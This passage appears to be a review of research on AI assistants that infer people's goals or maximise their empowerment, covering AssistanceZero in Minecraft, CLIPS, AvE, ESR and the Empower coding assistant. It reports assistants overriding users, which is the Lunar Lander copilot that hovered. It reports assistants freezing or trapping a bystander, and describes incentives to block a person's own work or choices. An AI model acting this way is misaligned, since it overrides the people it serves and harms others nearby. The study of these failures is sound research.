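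The planner still works through the goals one by one. As the number of recipes rose from two to six, each extra one added about 0.06 seconds. At that rate, the planner would take 16 hours to work through a million recipes and would never finish 10^400. Malik and colleagues write that they are "still far from addressing value alignment in the high dimensional and continuous real world".

### Why polynomial time is not enough

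Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the strongest guarantee so far, for a short game that a person and an assistant repeat many times. In each round, the person sees the current goal and takes one action, the assistant replies with one action, and both receive the reward. With N goals, M_H actions for the person and M_A for the assistant, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. For ten goals and five actions each, that is about 30 billion pairs.

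Their algorithms avoid searching all these pairs by using a pattern of diminishing returns. The assistant's policy amounts to a list of action–response pairs, such as fetching the cup when the person presses the red button. For each goal, the person picks the pair that serves it best. Adding a pair never hurts, but it helps less as the list grows, because fewer goals are still badly served. For problems with this pattern, fast methods can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

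Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the person and the assistant, each learning separately, can approach 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. The time they need to compute their moves is polynomial in N, M_H, M_A and the number of rounds, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of each. The average shortfall from the 63% shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how to interpret sequences of the person's actions, halving it takes only about four times as many.

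They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless RP = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with only one kind of error. Most computer scientists believe the two differ. The limit applies to the hardest games, so an assistant may do much better in a particular game.

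The guarantee assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round and that the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm. A real assistant would have to get the reward from the person. Each round is one action and one reply, whereas a building session has up to 1,500 steps whose effects accumulate.

When there are very many possible goals, the main obstacle is their number, N. A running time that is polynomial in N is fast only if N is small enough for a computer to go through every goal. A computer that checked 10^18 goals per second would need 10^382 seconds to check 10^400 goals once. In the model with five materials per cell, each extra cell multiplies N by five, so a running time polynomial in N is exponential in the number of cells in the house.

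### Proposing goals instead of listing them

Exact Bayesian updating has the same problem as planning, because, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, what an action reveals about a person's goal depends on what the person would have done under every other goal.

An assistant can approximate the update by tracking only a sample of the possible goals. Suppose someone is keying in an eight-digit number, and the assistant starts with 1,000 candidates drawn at random from the hundred million possibilities. After three digits, about one candidate will still fit, and after four there is a 90% chance that none will. The assistant therefore has to keep replacing the candidates that fail. After seeing 4071, for example, it can draw 1,000 new numbers that start with those digits. It never needs to store more than 1,000 goals, but it can't guess the next digit unless some numbers are more common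 than others.

Sequential Monte Carlo methods keep a weighted sample of hypotheses about the person's goal, multiply each weight by the probability of the latest action under that hypothesis, and shift computing effort to the hypotheses with the highest weights. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe an earlier method of this kind called sequential inverse plan search. It infers the goals of agents who plan as they go, so it doesn't have to compute in advance what an agent would do in every state under every goal.

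Sampling possible goals helps only if some of the samples are plausible. Random grids of blocks would almost never resemble a house, and in the model with five equally likely materials, the person's first five blocks would probably rule out all of 1,000 random grids. To propose plausible houses, the assistant again needs to know what houses look like.

### Using what the person says

People can also narrow down the possible goals by speaking. A sentence of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry up to 133 bits, although ordinary sentences carry far less because they are predictable. Sentences can be ambiguous too. If someone asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, the assistant has to work out which one they mean.

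Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) to infer a person's goal from both their words and their actions. It assumes the person makes a plan for both players and then mentions a few important steps of it. For every possible goal, CLIPS works out a plan and the instructions that could summarise it. A large language model (LLM) estimates how likely the person would be to express each instruction with the sentence they actually used. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the probability of the person's movements.

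Like Javdani and colleagues' robot, CLIPS doesn't treat its own moves as evidence about the goal, and it chooses actions with the QMDP approximation.

The researchers tested it on 30 problems in a grid game with four possible gems behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. The numbers below are the average probability that each version gave to the true goal:

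| Evidence used | Gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Spreading probability evenly over the four gems would score 0.25, so actions alone were barely informative. The problems deliberately included ambiguous instructions and uninformative movements, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use. People who judged the gem problems gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, while GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that could read images, gave it 0.29.

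Better inference also led to better help. In the gem game, a simulated person and an assistant took 26% more steps when the assistant inferred the goal from words alone than when it used CLIPS, and 68% more when it inferred the goal from actions alone.

CLIPS still lists every goal, which is feasible with 12 household tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach fails when there are too many goals, plans and instructions, and they suggest sequential Monte Carlo as a remedy.

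### One prediction for every cell

Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the contents of each cell separately, so it doesn't have to list or sample houses. For a grid of 1,100 cells and ten block types, its belief consists of 11,000 probabilities instead of 10^400.

This works because the reward also adds up cell by cell. To decide whether to place a stone block in a cell, the assistant needs only the probability that the cell will contain stone in the finished house. If the network gives a 70% chance of stone and a 30% chance of an empty cell, the expected reward for placing stone is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

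Predicting each cell separately leaves out how the cells depend on one another. Suppose a house has one door, equally likely to be on the left or the right. The network can give each position a 50% chance, but it could give the same numbers for a house that might have two doors or none. This matters less than it seems, because the network makes new predictions after every action. Once the person has put a door on the left, the network can lower the chance of a door on the right.

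The network reads the history of the session and has four outputs, which the paper calls heads:

- a policy head, which suggests promising actions for the assistant;
- a value head, which estimates the total future reward;
- a reward parameter head, which predicts the block type in each cell of the finished house;
- a human action head, which predicts what the person will do next.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. The search uses the rules of the game to determine what each move leads to and who has won. An assistant has no such rules to determine what the person will do next or what reward an action will bring, so AssistanceZero predicts both.

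A single simulation in the search goes as follows:

1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring those with high estimated values and those that it has rarely tried but the policy head recommends.
2. It draws an action for the person from the human action head and works out the new arrangement of blocks.
3. It estimates the reward from the predicted contents of the cells.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that it has not yet explored, and asks the value head how good that situation is.
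5. It uses the result to update the estimated value of every action along the way.

AssistanceZero runs 100 such simulations for each move during training and then plays the move that the search visited most often, with some randomness. When a simulated person places a block, the network treats it as evidence about the house, so the search can account for the assistant knowing more later.

Training alternates between playing and learning. During play, a simulated person builds a house from the training set while the assistant tries to help. The network then adjusts its four outputs to match the moves chosen by the search, the rewards that followed, the actual house and the person's actual moves. Laidlaw and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 64 steps in 256 parallel games, for a total of about 8.2 million steps, or more than 5,000 full-length sessions.

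Without memory of the session, the assistant built nothing useful. The network also tended to adapt too closely to the most recent houses, so the researchers penalised predictions that were far from its earlier ones. Without the penalty, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from about 25% to 18%, though both figures are uncertain by around five points.

### Why learning from reward alone failed

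Before building AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. When the house plan was hidden, PPO learned to do almost nothing. It easily learned to build the house when given the plan, so the failure was not due to the large grid or the thousands of actions.

Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong and lose a point, so the easiest thing to learn from the rewards is to stop building. Anything subtler is lost in noise, because the shared reward also changes with the person's moves and even a sensible guess about an unknown house will sometimes lose a point. PPO has to use this one noisy signal to learn both how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction. AssistanceZero learns to predict by comparing its guesses with the actual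 house, which gives it the correct answer for every cell.

The researchers tried to rescue PPO. They rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added an extra training signal for choosing the right material. Each assistant then helped a simulated person with 1,000 houses that it had not met in training:

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Person's placings and breakings | Total share completed |
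|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO, best version | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it places could be dangerous, because this gives it an incentive to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

When the researchers turned off the tree search after training and used only the policy head to select actions, AssistanceZero did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. The assistant evidently needs the search to learn a good policy, but not to act on that policy after training.

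### Eight simulated builders

The assistant trains with a simulated person, so it may learn to interpret behavior that differs from a real person's. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior to find out which is safest to train with.

Two of the simulated people build to earn reward. One uses PPO with a bonus for varied behaviour, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational person, and the other uses AlphaZero. Three imitate real people, using recordings of them building alone, building with a human assistant, or both. The last three use a method called piKL, which adds a tree search to one of the imitation models so that the simulated person builds like a human but also looks ahead.

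All the recordings came from 18 sessions with five people. The researchers measured how badly each model predicted what people did, using cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to their actual moves. These are the two reward-based models, and the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings:

| Simulated builder | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
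|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model predicts people's moves very poorly. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would score 9.9, which is better than the model's 12.23. It is the model closest to the standard assumption in IRL. It builds much faster than people do, and it puts so much probability on the efficient move that it leaves almost none for the moves people actually make.

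The imitation models predict individual moves well, but their small errors accumulate, so they fall behind humans. The piKL models predict moves nearly as well and work at a human pace.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. A wrong human model affects the help a person gets, as the earlier theory predicted, but 18 recorded sessions were enough to find a much better model for this game.

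### Sixteen people and their houses

The final assistant trained with the piKL model that used all the recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two others trained the way companies train chatbots and coding assistants. The pretrained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict the builder's next move without seeing the plans, and then made the moves it predicted. The fine-tuned assistant started from the pretrained network and learned to imitate a human expert who had helped in the recorded sessions.

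When helping the simulated person, the pretrained assistant built 2.3% of the house, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9%, and AssistanceZero built 26.0%. The person's own place and break actions fell from 245 to 179 with AssistanceZero, but only to about 240 with either of the other assistants.

The comparison favours AssistanceZero in one respect, because it could practise for millions of steps while the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate. The researchers did search through 540 combinations of training settings to get the best from the fine-tuned assistant. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to shape a chatbot's final behaviour. It would have required people to judge single moves, and more than half of an assistant's moves are just walking around.

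In a later study, sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. Like the assistants, the expert couldn't see the plan. Participants were told nothing about the assistants.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals are ±0.3 to ±0.5 points. AssistanceZero closed about 60% of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

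Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. A single broken block carries few bits by the opening count, but it was enough for the assistant to infer the height of a whole wall, because the network had learned that walls tend to be level.

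### How much the 10^400 proves

AssistanceZero shows that an assistant can help when there are far too many possible goals to list, but not that it can find any one of 10^400 goals. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, and the assistant had learned what such houses have in common. Nobody has measured the entropy of this learned prior, so the effective number of houses it had to choose between is unknown and could be hundreds of orders of magnitude below 10^400.

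A better test, which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't try, would be to ask people to build something else, such as a bridge or a sculpture. By Fern and colleagues' reasoning, an assistant with the wrong prior should make more mistakes, and in Minecraft each mistake would take work to undo.

The reward was also unusually convenient because each cell is right or wrong by itself, so a separate prediction for each cell is enough to score any move. Many goals don't divide up this way. If a programmer wants code that passes a set of tests, predicting the most likely character at each position helps little, because one wrong character can make every test fail. For such goals, the assistant's belief has to represent how the parts depend on each other.

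Training also required the true plan, because the reward parameter head learned by comparing its predictions with it. A simulator can always supply that plan, but recordings of real people rarely come with an exact statement of what they wanted.

Finally, the evidence from people is limited, since only five supplied the recordings and sixteen tested the result. All sixteen had built the house at least once before working with an assistant, so they may have worked more steadily than someone who is still deciding.

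### Goals written in words

Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to chatbots. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One LLM would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear. A coding assistant whose goal includes tests that the user can't see would also have a reason to fix bugs that the user hasn't noticed.

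Written goals are another way to avoid a long list, because one sentence can cover a huge number of detailed goals. In the model with five materials per cell, "the roof is red brick" specifies the material of every roof cell. If the assistant knows that the roof has 64 cells, the sentence removes about 149 bits of uncertainty, though it doesn't specify the rest of the house.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) presents a framework called open-universe assistance games, in which the user's preferences can be anything expressible in language and can change during the conversation. An ordinary assistance game, by contrast, fixes the set of possible goals before play begins. The paper's method, GOOD, uses an LLM to track hypotheses about the user's goals as the dialogue proceeds. Like sequential Monte Carlo, GOOD works with a changing set of candidates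 and never needs a full list of possible goals.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) comes close to the game that Laidlaw and colleagues outlined. Its method, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's hidden intent determines the reward for the final result. The assistant can weigh the value of asking a question against that of going ahead. It models the user with an LLM that receives an intent and replies as a person with that intent would. The assistant can give this LLM hypothetical intents as well as the true one, and so anticipate how different users would answer the same question.

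Both approaches use an LLM's knowledge of what people usually want and say as a structured prior, instead of treating every goal on a list as equally likely. An LLM may still leave out unusual goals, and its simulated users may express themselves more clearly or consistently than real users do. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their simulated builders with recordings of people and found that the near-optimal ones were poor models of human builders. Simulated users need the same comparison with real conversations before anyone relies on an assistant that learned from them.

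## Whether an assistant needs to know the goal

Training AssistanceZero required finished plans. An assistant that only expands what the person can do needs neither plans nor a list of goals, so it is attractive if it helps nearly as much as AssistanceZero. Experiments with AvE, ESR and a coding assistant called Empower give some idea of how much such assistants help.

### Moving blocks out of the way

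Du and colleagues first compared AvE with goal inference on a grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal cell but can't move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block to a free neighbouring cell, and it sees everything except the goal. The person starts either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side.

The goal-inferring assistant updates a belief after each of the person's moves. Its list of candidates contained either two cells or every cell, and one version of the short list left out the true goal. Each assistant faced 100 random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not arrived within 1,000 steps. These are the success rates, with the average number of steps in the successful trials:

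| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates | 100% (4.4 steps) | 100% (2.6 steps) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Goal inference, true goal missing | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment, from counting end states | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |
| Empowerment, from the variance of end states | 99% (8.8) | 100% (6.7) |
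| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |

With a short and correct list, inference worked better, and from the centre it got the person to the goal almost twice as fast. When the list was long or incorrect, the assistant sometimes moved a block onto the true goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, so the assistant got no more evidence and the trial never ended.

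A better goal-inferring assistant might have avoided this. Someone who walks up to a block and stops is probably trying to get to the cell underneath, and Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic assistant drew a similar conclusion from a cook who waited. An assistant that weighs the costs under every goal it thinks possible, according to how likely each one is, like Javdani and colleagues' robot, would also have a reason not to cover a cell that could be the goal. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant maximising empowerment would move the block away again, and they suggest combining the two methods.

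### Landing with a copilot

Du and colleagues also tested AvE with people, using Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to steer a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot program receives the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the landing site. It overrides a command when it estimates that another would be much better.

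The researchers trained two copilots by reinforcement learning, both with a reward for landing at the right site. One also received a small bonus for empowerment, estimated from ten random rollouts. Inferring where the player was heading would therefore help either copilot get the landing reward. The experiment can show that empowerment improves an assistant trained with this reward, but not that empowerment can replace information about the goal.

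With simulated pilots, the benefit of the empowering copilot depended on the pilot's weakness. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 12% of games when flying alone, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the empowering one. A pilot that kept repeating its previous action did about equally well with either copilot.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. They reported more control over the craft with the empowering copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

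The empowering copilot helped by slowing and steadying the craft, which left players with less control over sideways movement. When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft can reach more places from the air than after it has landed, so landing, the player's goal, reduces the empowerment that the copilot was maximising.

### More blocks, but few goals

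In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues made the grid task progressively harder by using 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. They compared ESR with AvE, Du and colleagues' goal inference, and reward inference by IQ-Learn, which fits action values to behaviour and derives a reward from them. With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better and the earlier methods failed. AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

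One of the paper's illustrations shows a 5 × 5 grid. If all four versions used that size, going from 2 to 10 blocks raised the number of arrangements of blocks and person from 6,900 to about 49 million, but the person could still have at most 25 goals. The test therefore shows that ESR can handle more complicated states, and an unmanageable number of goals can't be why goal inference failed.

Myers and colleagues also tried an assistant that considered only the immediate gain in influence. It did far worse than the usual version, which looks about ten steps ahead. This makes sense in a crowded grid, where the assistant may have to move one block before it can move another out of the person's way.

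### A kitchen with one goal

The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve dishes together. The person was again simulated, this time by a network trained to imitate human players. The average scores were:

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
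| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. The table is weaker evidence against goal inference, because reward inference did no better than random movement in two kitchens and much worse in the third. An assistant that had learned even roughly what the cook wanted should do better than one that moves at random. Either IQ-Learn recovered a poor reward or the assistant learned to act on it badly, and the scores don't show which.

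IQ-Learn was also the only method representing the classical view in the comparison. The table includes no assistant that keeps a belief over goals, and none trained on the true score, which would have shown how much help was possible. The cook always wants to serve dishes, so the test involves no uncertainty about which of many goals a person has.

In Coordination Ring, Myers and colleagues noticed that ESR waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Filling a second pot that was already nearly full might have produced a dish sooner, but the assistant chose the cook's pot because this gave the cook's action more effect.

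The paper describes these kitchens as "image-based". According to its appendix, the networks have convolutional layers, which suit images, but their input is the game's state plus extra layers that mark each player's action. The appendix does not mention camera images or rendered frames, so the input appears to be a symbolic map of the kitchen, which is much easier to interpret than a photograph.

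ESR also needs a record of the person's actions. A game logs every button press, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to infer from video whether someone was reaching for an onion or wiping the counter. Myers and colleagues list this as a main limitation, along with the lack of experiments with real people.

### Writing only the predictable code

Ellis, Myers and colleagues tested a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that begins well and then solves the wrong problem, leaving the programmer to find and fix the mistake. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop before the programmer has a real choice to make.

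Empower cuts finished programs at random points and keeps the longest opening stretch of each continuation whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) have probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4. Their running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.36. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

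Empowerment measures how much information a person's actions carry about the future, and an action can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about the action itself. Someone typing predictable code therefore has little measured influence, and loses little if the assistant types it for them. But unpredictable code may not matter much either. A variable's name can be hard to guess and have no effect on what the program does, yet Empower would leave it to the programmer, just as it would a design decision.

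The assistant still infers some of what the programmer wants. It is instructed to infer what the next piece of code should be, and a good prediction requires some idea of the program's purpose. But it only has to be right about the next few tokens, and it stops when several continuations are plausible.

In the simulated tests, the language model Gemma-3-27B played the programmer on 554 competition problems. At each turn it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The baselines were untrained assistants and assistants fine-tuned to write continuations of a fixed length. These are the shares of problems solved, with standard errors of one to two percentage points:

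| Assistant model | Empower | Best fine-tuned baseline | Best untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% |

Empower also came first when a larger Llama model played the programmer, though the trained Qwen3-8B scored only 21.8%, against 19.8% for the untrained version. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but in the full results only the most favourable comparison reaches about that figure, and the smallest improvement over a fine-tuned baseline is 31%. The results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so Empower could have led partly because the other assistants hindered the programmer.

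### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to work on one of two short Python problems. Participants spent 25 minutes without an assistant and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

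Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test of whether Empower is better. A two-sided test would give 0.03. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which is not a statistically significant majority.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
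| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Participants preferred an assistant that wrote less. Based on the rates, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people kept about 570 characters from Empower and 1,430 from the untrained assistant. Some of that extra code may have been wrong or useless. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more of the problem with either assistant, so the study shows that people like fewer and shorter interruptions, but not that they program better with Empower.

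The human study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. A continuation counted as predictable if it was at least 6% likely, rather than about 80%, because participants in a pilot had tended to prefer that version. With this setting, Empower completes much more than obvious text.

### Goals that use up options

The copilot that hovered is a small example of an objection that Myers and colleagues raise themselves, which is that people sometimes want things that reduce their choices. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not stop them from having a child.

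A rough example illustrates the conflict. Suppose a couple choose evenly among 16 destinations every year, which gives them 4 bits of influence over the year ahead. With a child they would choose among four, for 2 bits. They are equally likely to have a child or not, so that decision is worth 1 bit. If the assistant leaves the decision to them, they can expect 3 bits a year afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 1 + 27 = 28 bits. If the assistant prevents them from having a child, they lose the 1 bit but keep 4 bits every year, for a total of 36, so an assistant that maximised this total would interfere.

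One reply is that the calculation leaves out the choices that come with a child, such as where the child goes to school. Including them could reverse the answer. But someone then has to decide which outcomes count as different, which requires some idea of what people care about.

ESR avoids part of the problem by measuring influence under the couple's actual behaviour. If they go to the same beach every year, losing the other destinations doesn't reduce their measured influence. A couple who travel widely could still face the problem.

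*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures a person's power by the goals they could attain. Having a child would be one of those goals, so preventing it would count as a loss, but the assistant might still sacrifice that goal to keep enough others attainable. In the classical view, this conflict doesn't arise if the assistant correctly infers that the couple want a child, because it then has no reason to protect options they are willing to give up.

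### Harm to people nearby

An assistant that works for one person can take options away from another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 generated layouts on a 5 × 5 grid with a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. The assistant serves only the user. It counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander has less influence over their position three steps later than they would with an assistant that acts at random.

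The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. They call the second objective goal inference, but according to the appendix this assistant can see the user's goal. With 100 layouts for each level of ability, the assistants disempowered the bystander in these shares of layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
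|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The first two differences are not statistically significant, but the last two are. Knowing the goal therefore didn't protect the bystander, and it made the bystander worse off when the assistant had more power. The assistant pursuing the goal often froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this, according to Yang and colleagues, because its calculations treated the bystander's movements as random rather than as interference.

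The empowering assistant harmed the bystander in other ways. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there.

The percentages depend on the test's design. Its generator traps the user behind boxes and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so moving boxes can often hurt the bystander more than it can help. In the last condition, the random assistant also sometimes freezes the bystander, which lowers the baseline and may explain part of the 27%.

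One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. It also gave both people equal weight, which someone who has bought a personal assistant may not accept. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one decision, to decide how an assistant should add up several people's power.

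### Help that requires choosing

Opening doors or clearing blocks can serve many goals at once, but other help requires the assistant to choose. Suppose a person wants to go through one of eight closed doors and the assistant has time to open two. Every pair of doors offers the person the same number of options, and without any information about the goal, each pair has a 25% chance of including the right door. If the person's first steps make one door 70% likely, an assistant that infers goals can open that door and one other, and will open the right door at least 70% of the time.

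ESR could favour the doors that the person often uses, but its measure can also give the assistant less reason to help when the person's next move is obvious. If someone standing at a door is equally likely to go through it or turn back, their choice can carry up to 1 bit of information about where they will be. If there is a 99% chance that they will go through, it can carry at most 0.08 bits. The assistant therefore gets a much larger reward for opening the door for someone who is undecided than for someone who will almost certainly use it.

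Empower instead takes over predictable actions. Once a programmer has chosen an algorithm, much of the code that follows is predictable, and the assistant can write it. The assistant can therefore give specific help without guessing the person's final goal, provided that a wrong suggestion is easy to reject. AssistanceZero also gave specific help when it lowered a wall after a single correction, but it had to predict the finished wall to do that.

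### A comparison with real people

No published study appears to have tested a large-scale goal-inferring assistant against an empowering one with real people. AssistanceZero's human study didn't include an empowering assistant, and in Ellis and colleagues' study, programmers compared Empower with an untrained model.

The Minecraft game would be a reasonable setting for such a test, because it has many possible goals and researchers can check the result against the plan. Both assistants should train with the same simulated builders for the same number of steps. They should then help people with ordinary houses, with bridges or sculptures that don't fit a prior learned from houses, and with plans that change halfway through.

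The test would need to record how much of the structure people finish, how long they take, how many actions they need and how much of the assistant's work they undo. It would also need a group working alone. Ratings can't replace these measures, because people could rate either kind of assistant higher for reasons unrelated to how well it helped. People in Javdani and colleagues' study tended to favour the slower system, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations with language models receive higher ratings when the conversations have more potential to disempower the user.

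To test whether people keep control, researchers need to give them a reason to use it. They could ask participants to change the plan without warning and measure how quickly the assistant stops working on the old one. They could also have participants build alone afterwards, to see whether the assistant left them more or less capable. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) does something related by scoring language models on whether they guide a simulated student without giving away the answer, but it doesn't measure what a real student learns.

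Such a study would need more participants than the earlier ones. Empower was preferred by 14 of 18 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 94% for the share of programmers who would prefer it. Two assistants that both help will probably differ less than a trained assistant and an untrained one, so a study of that size could easily miss the difference.
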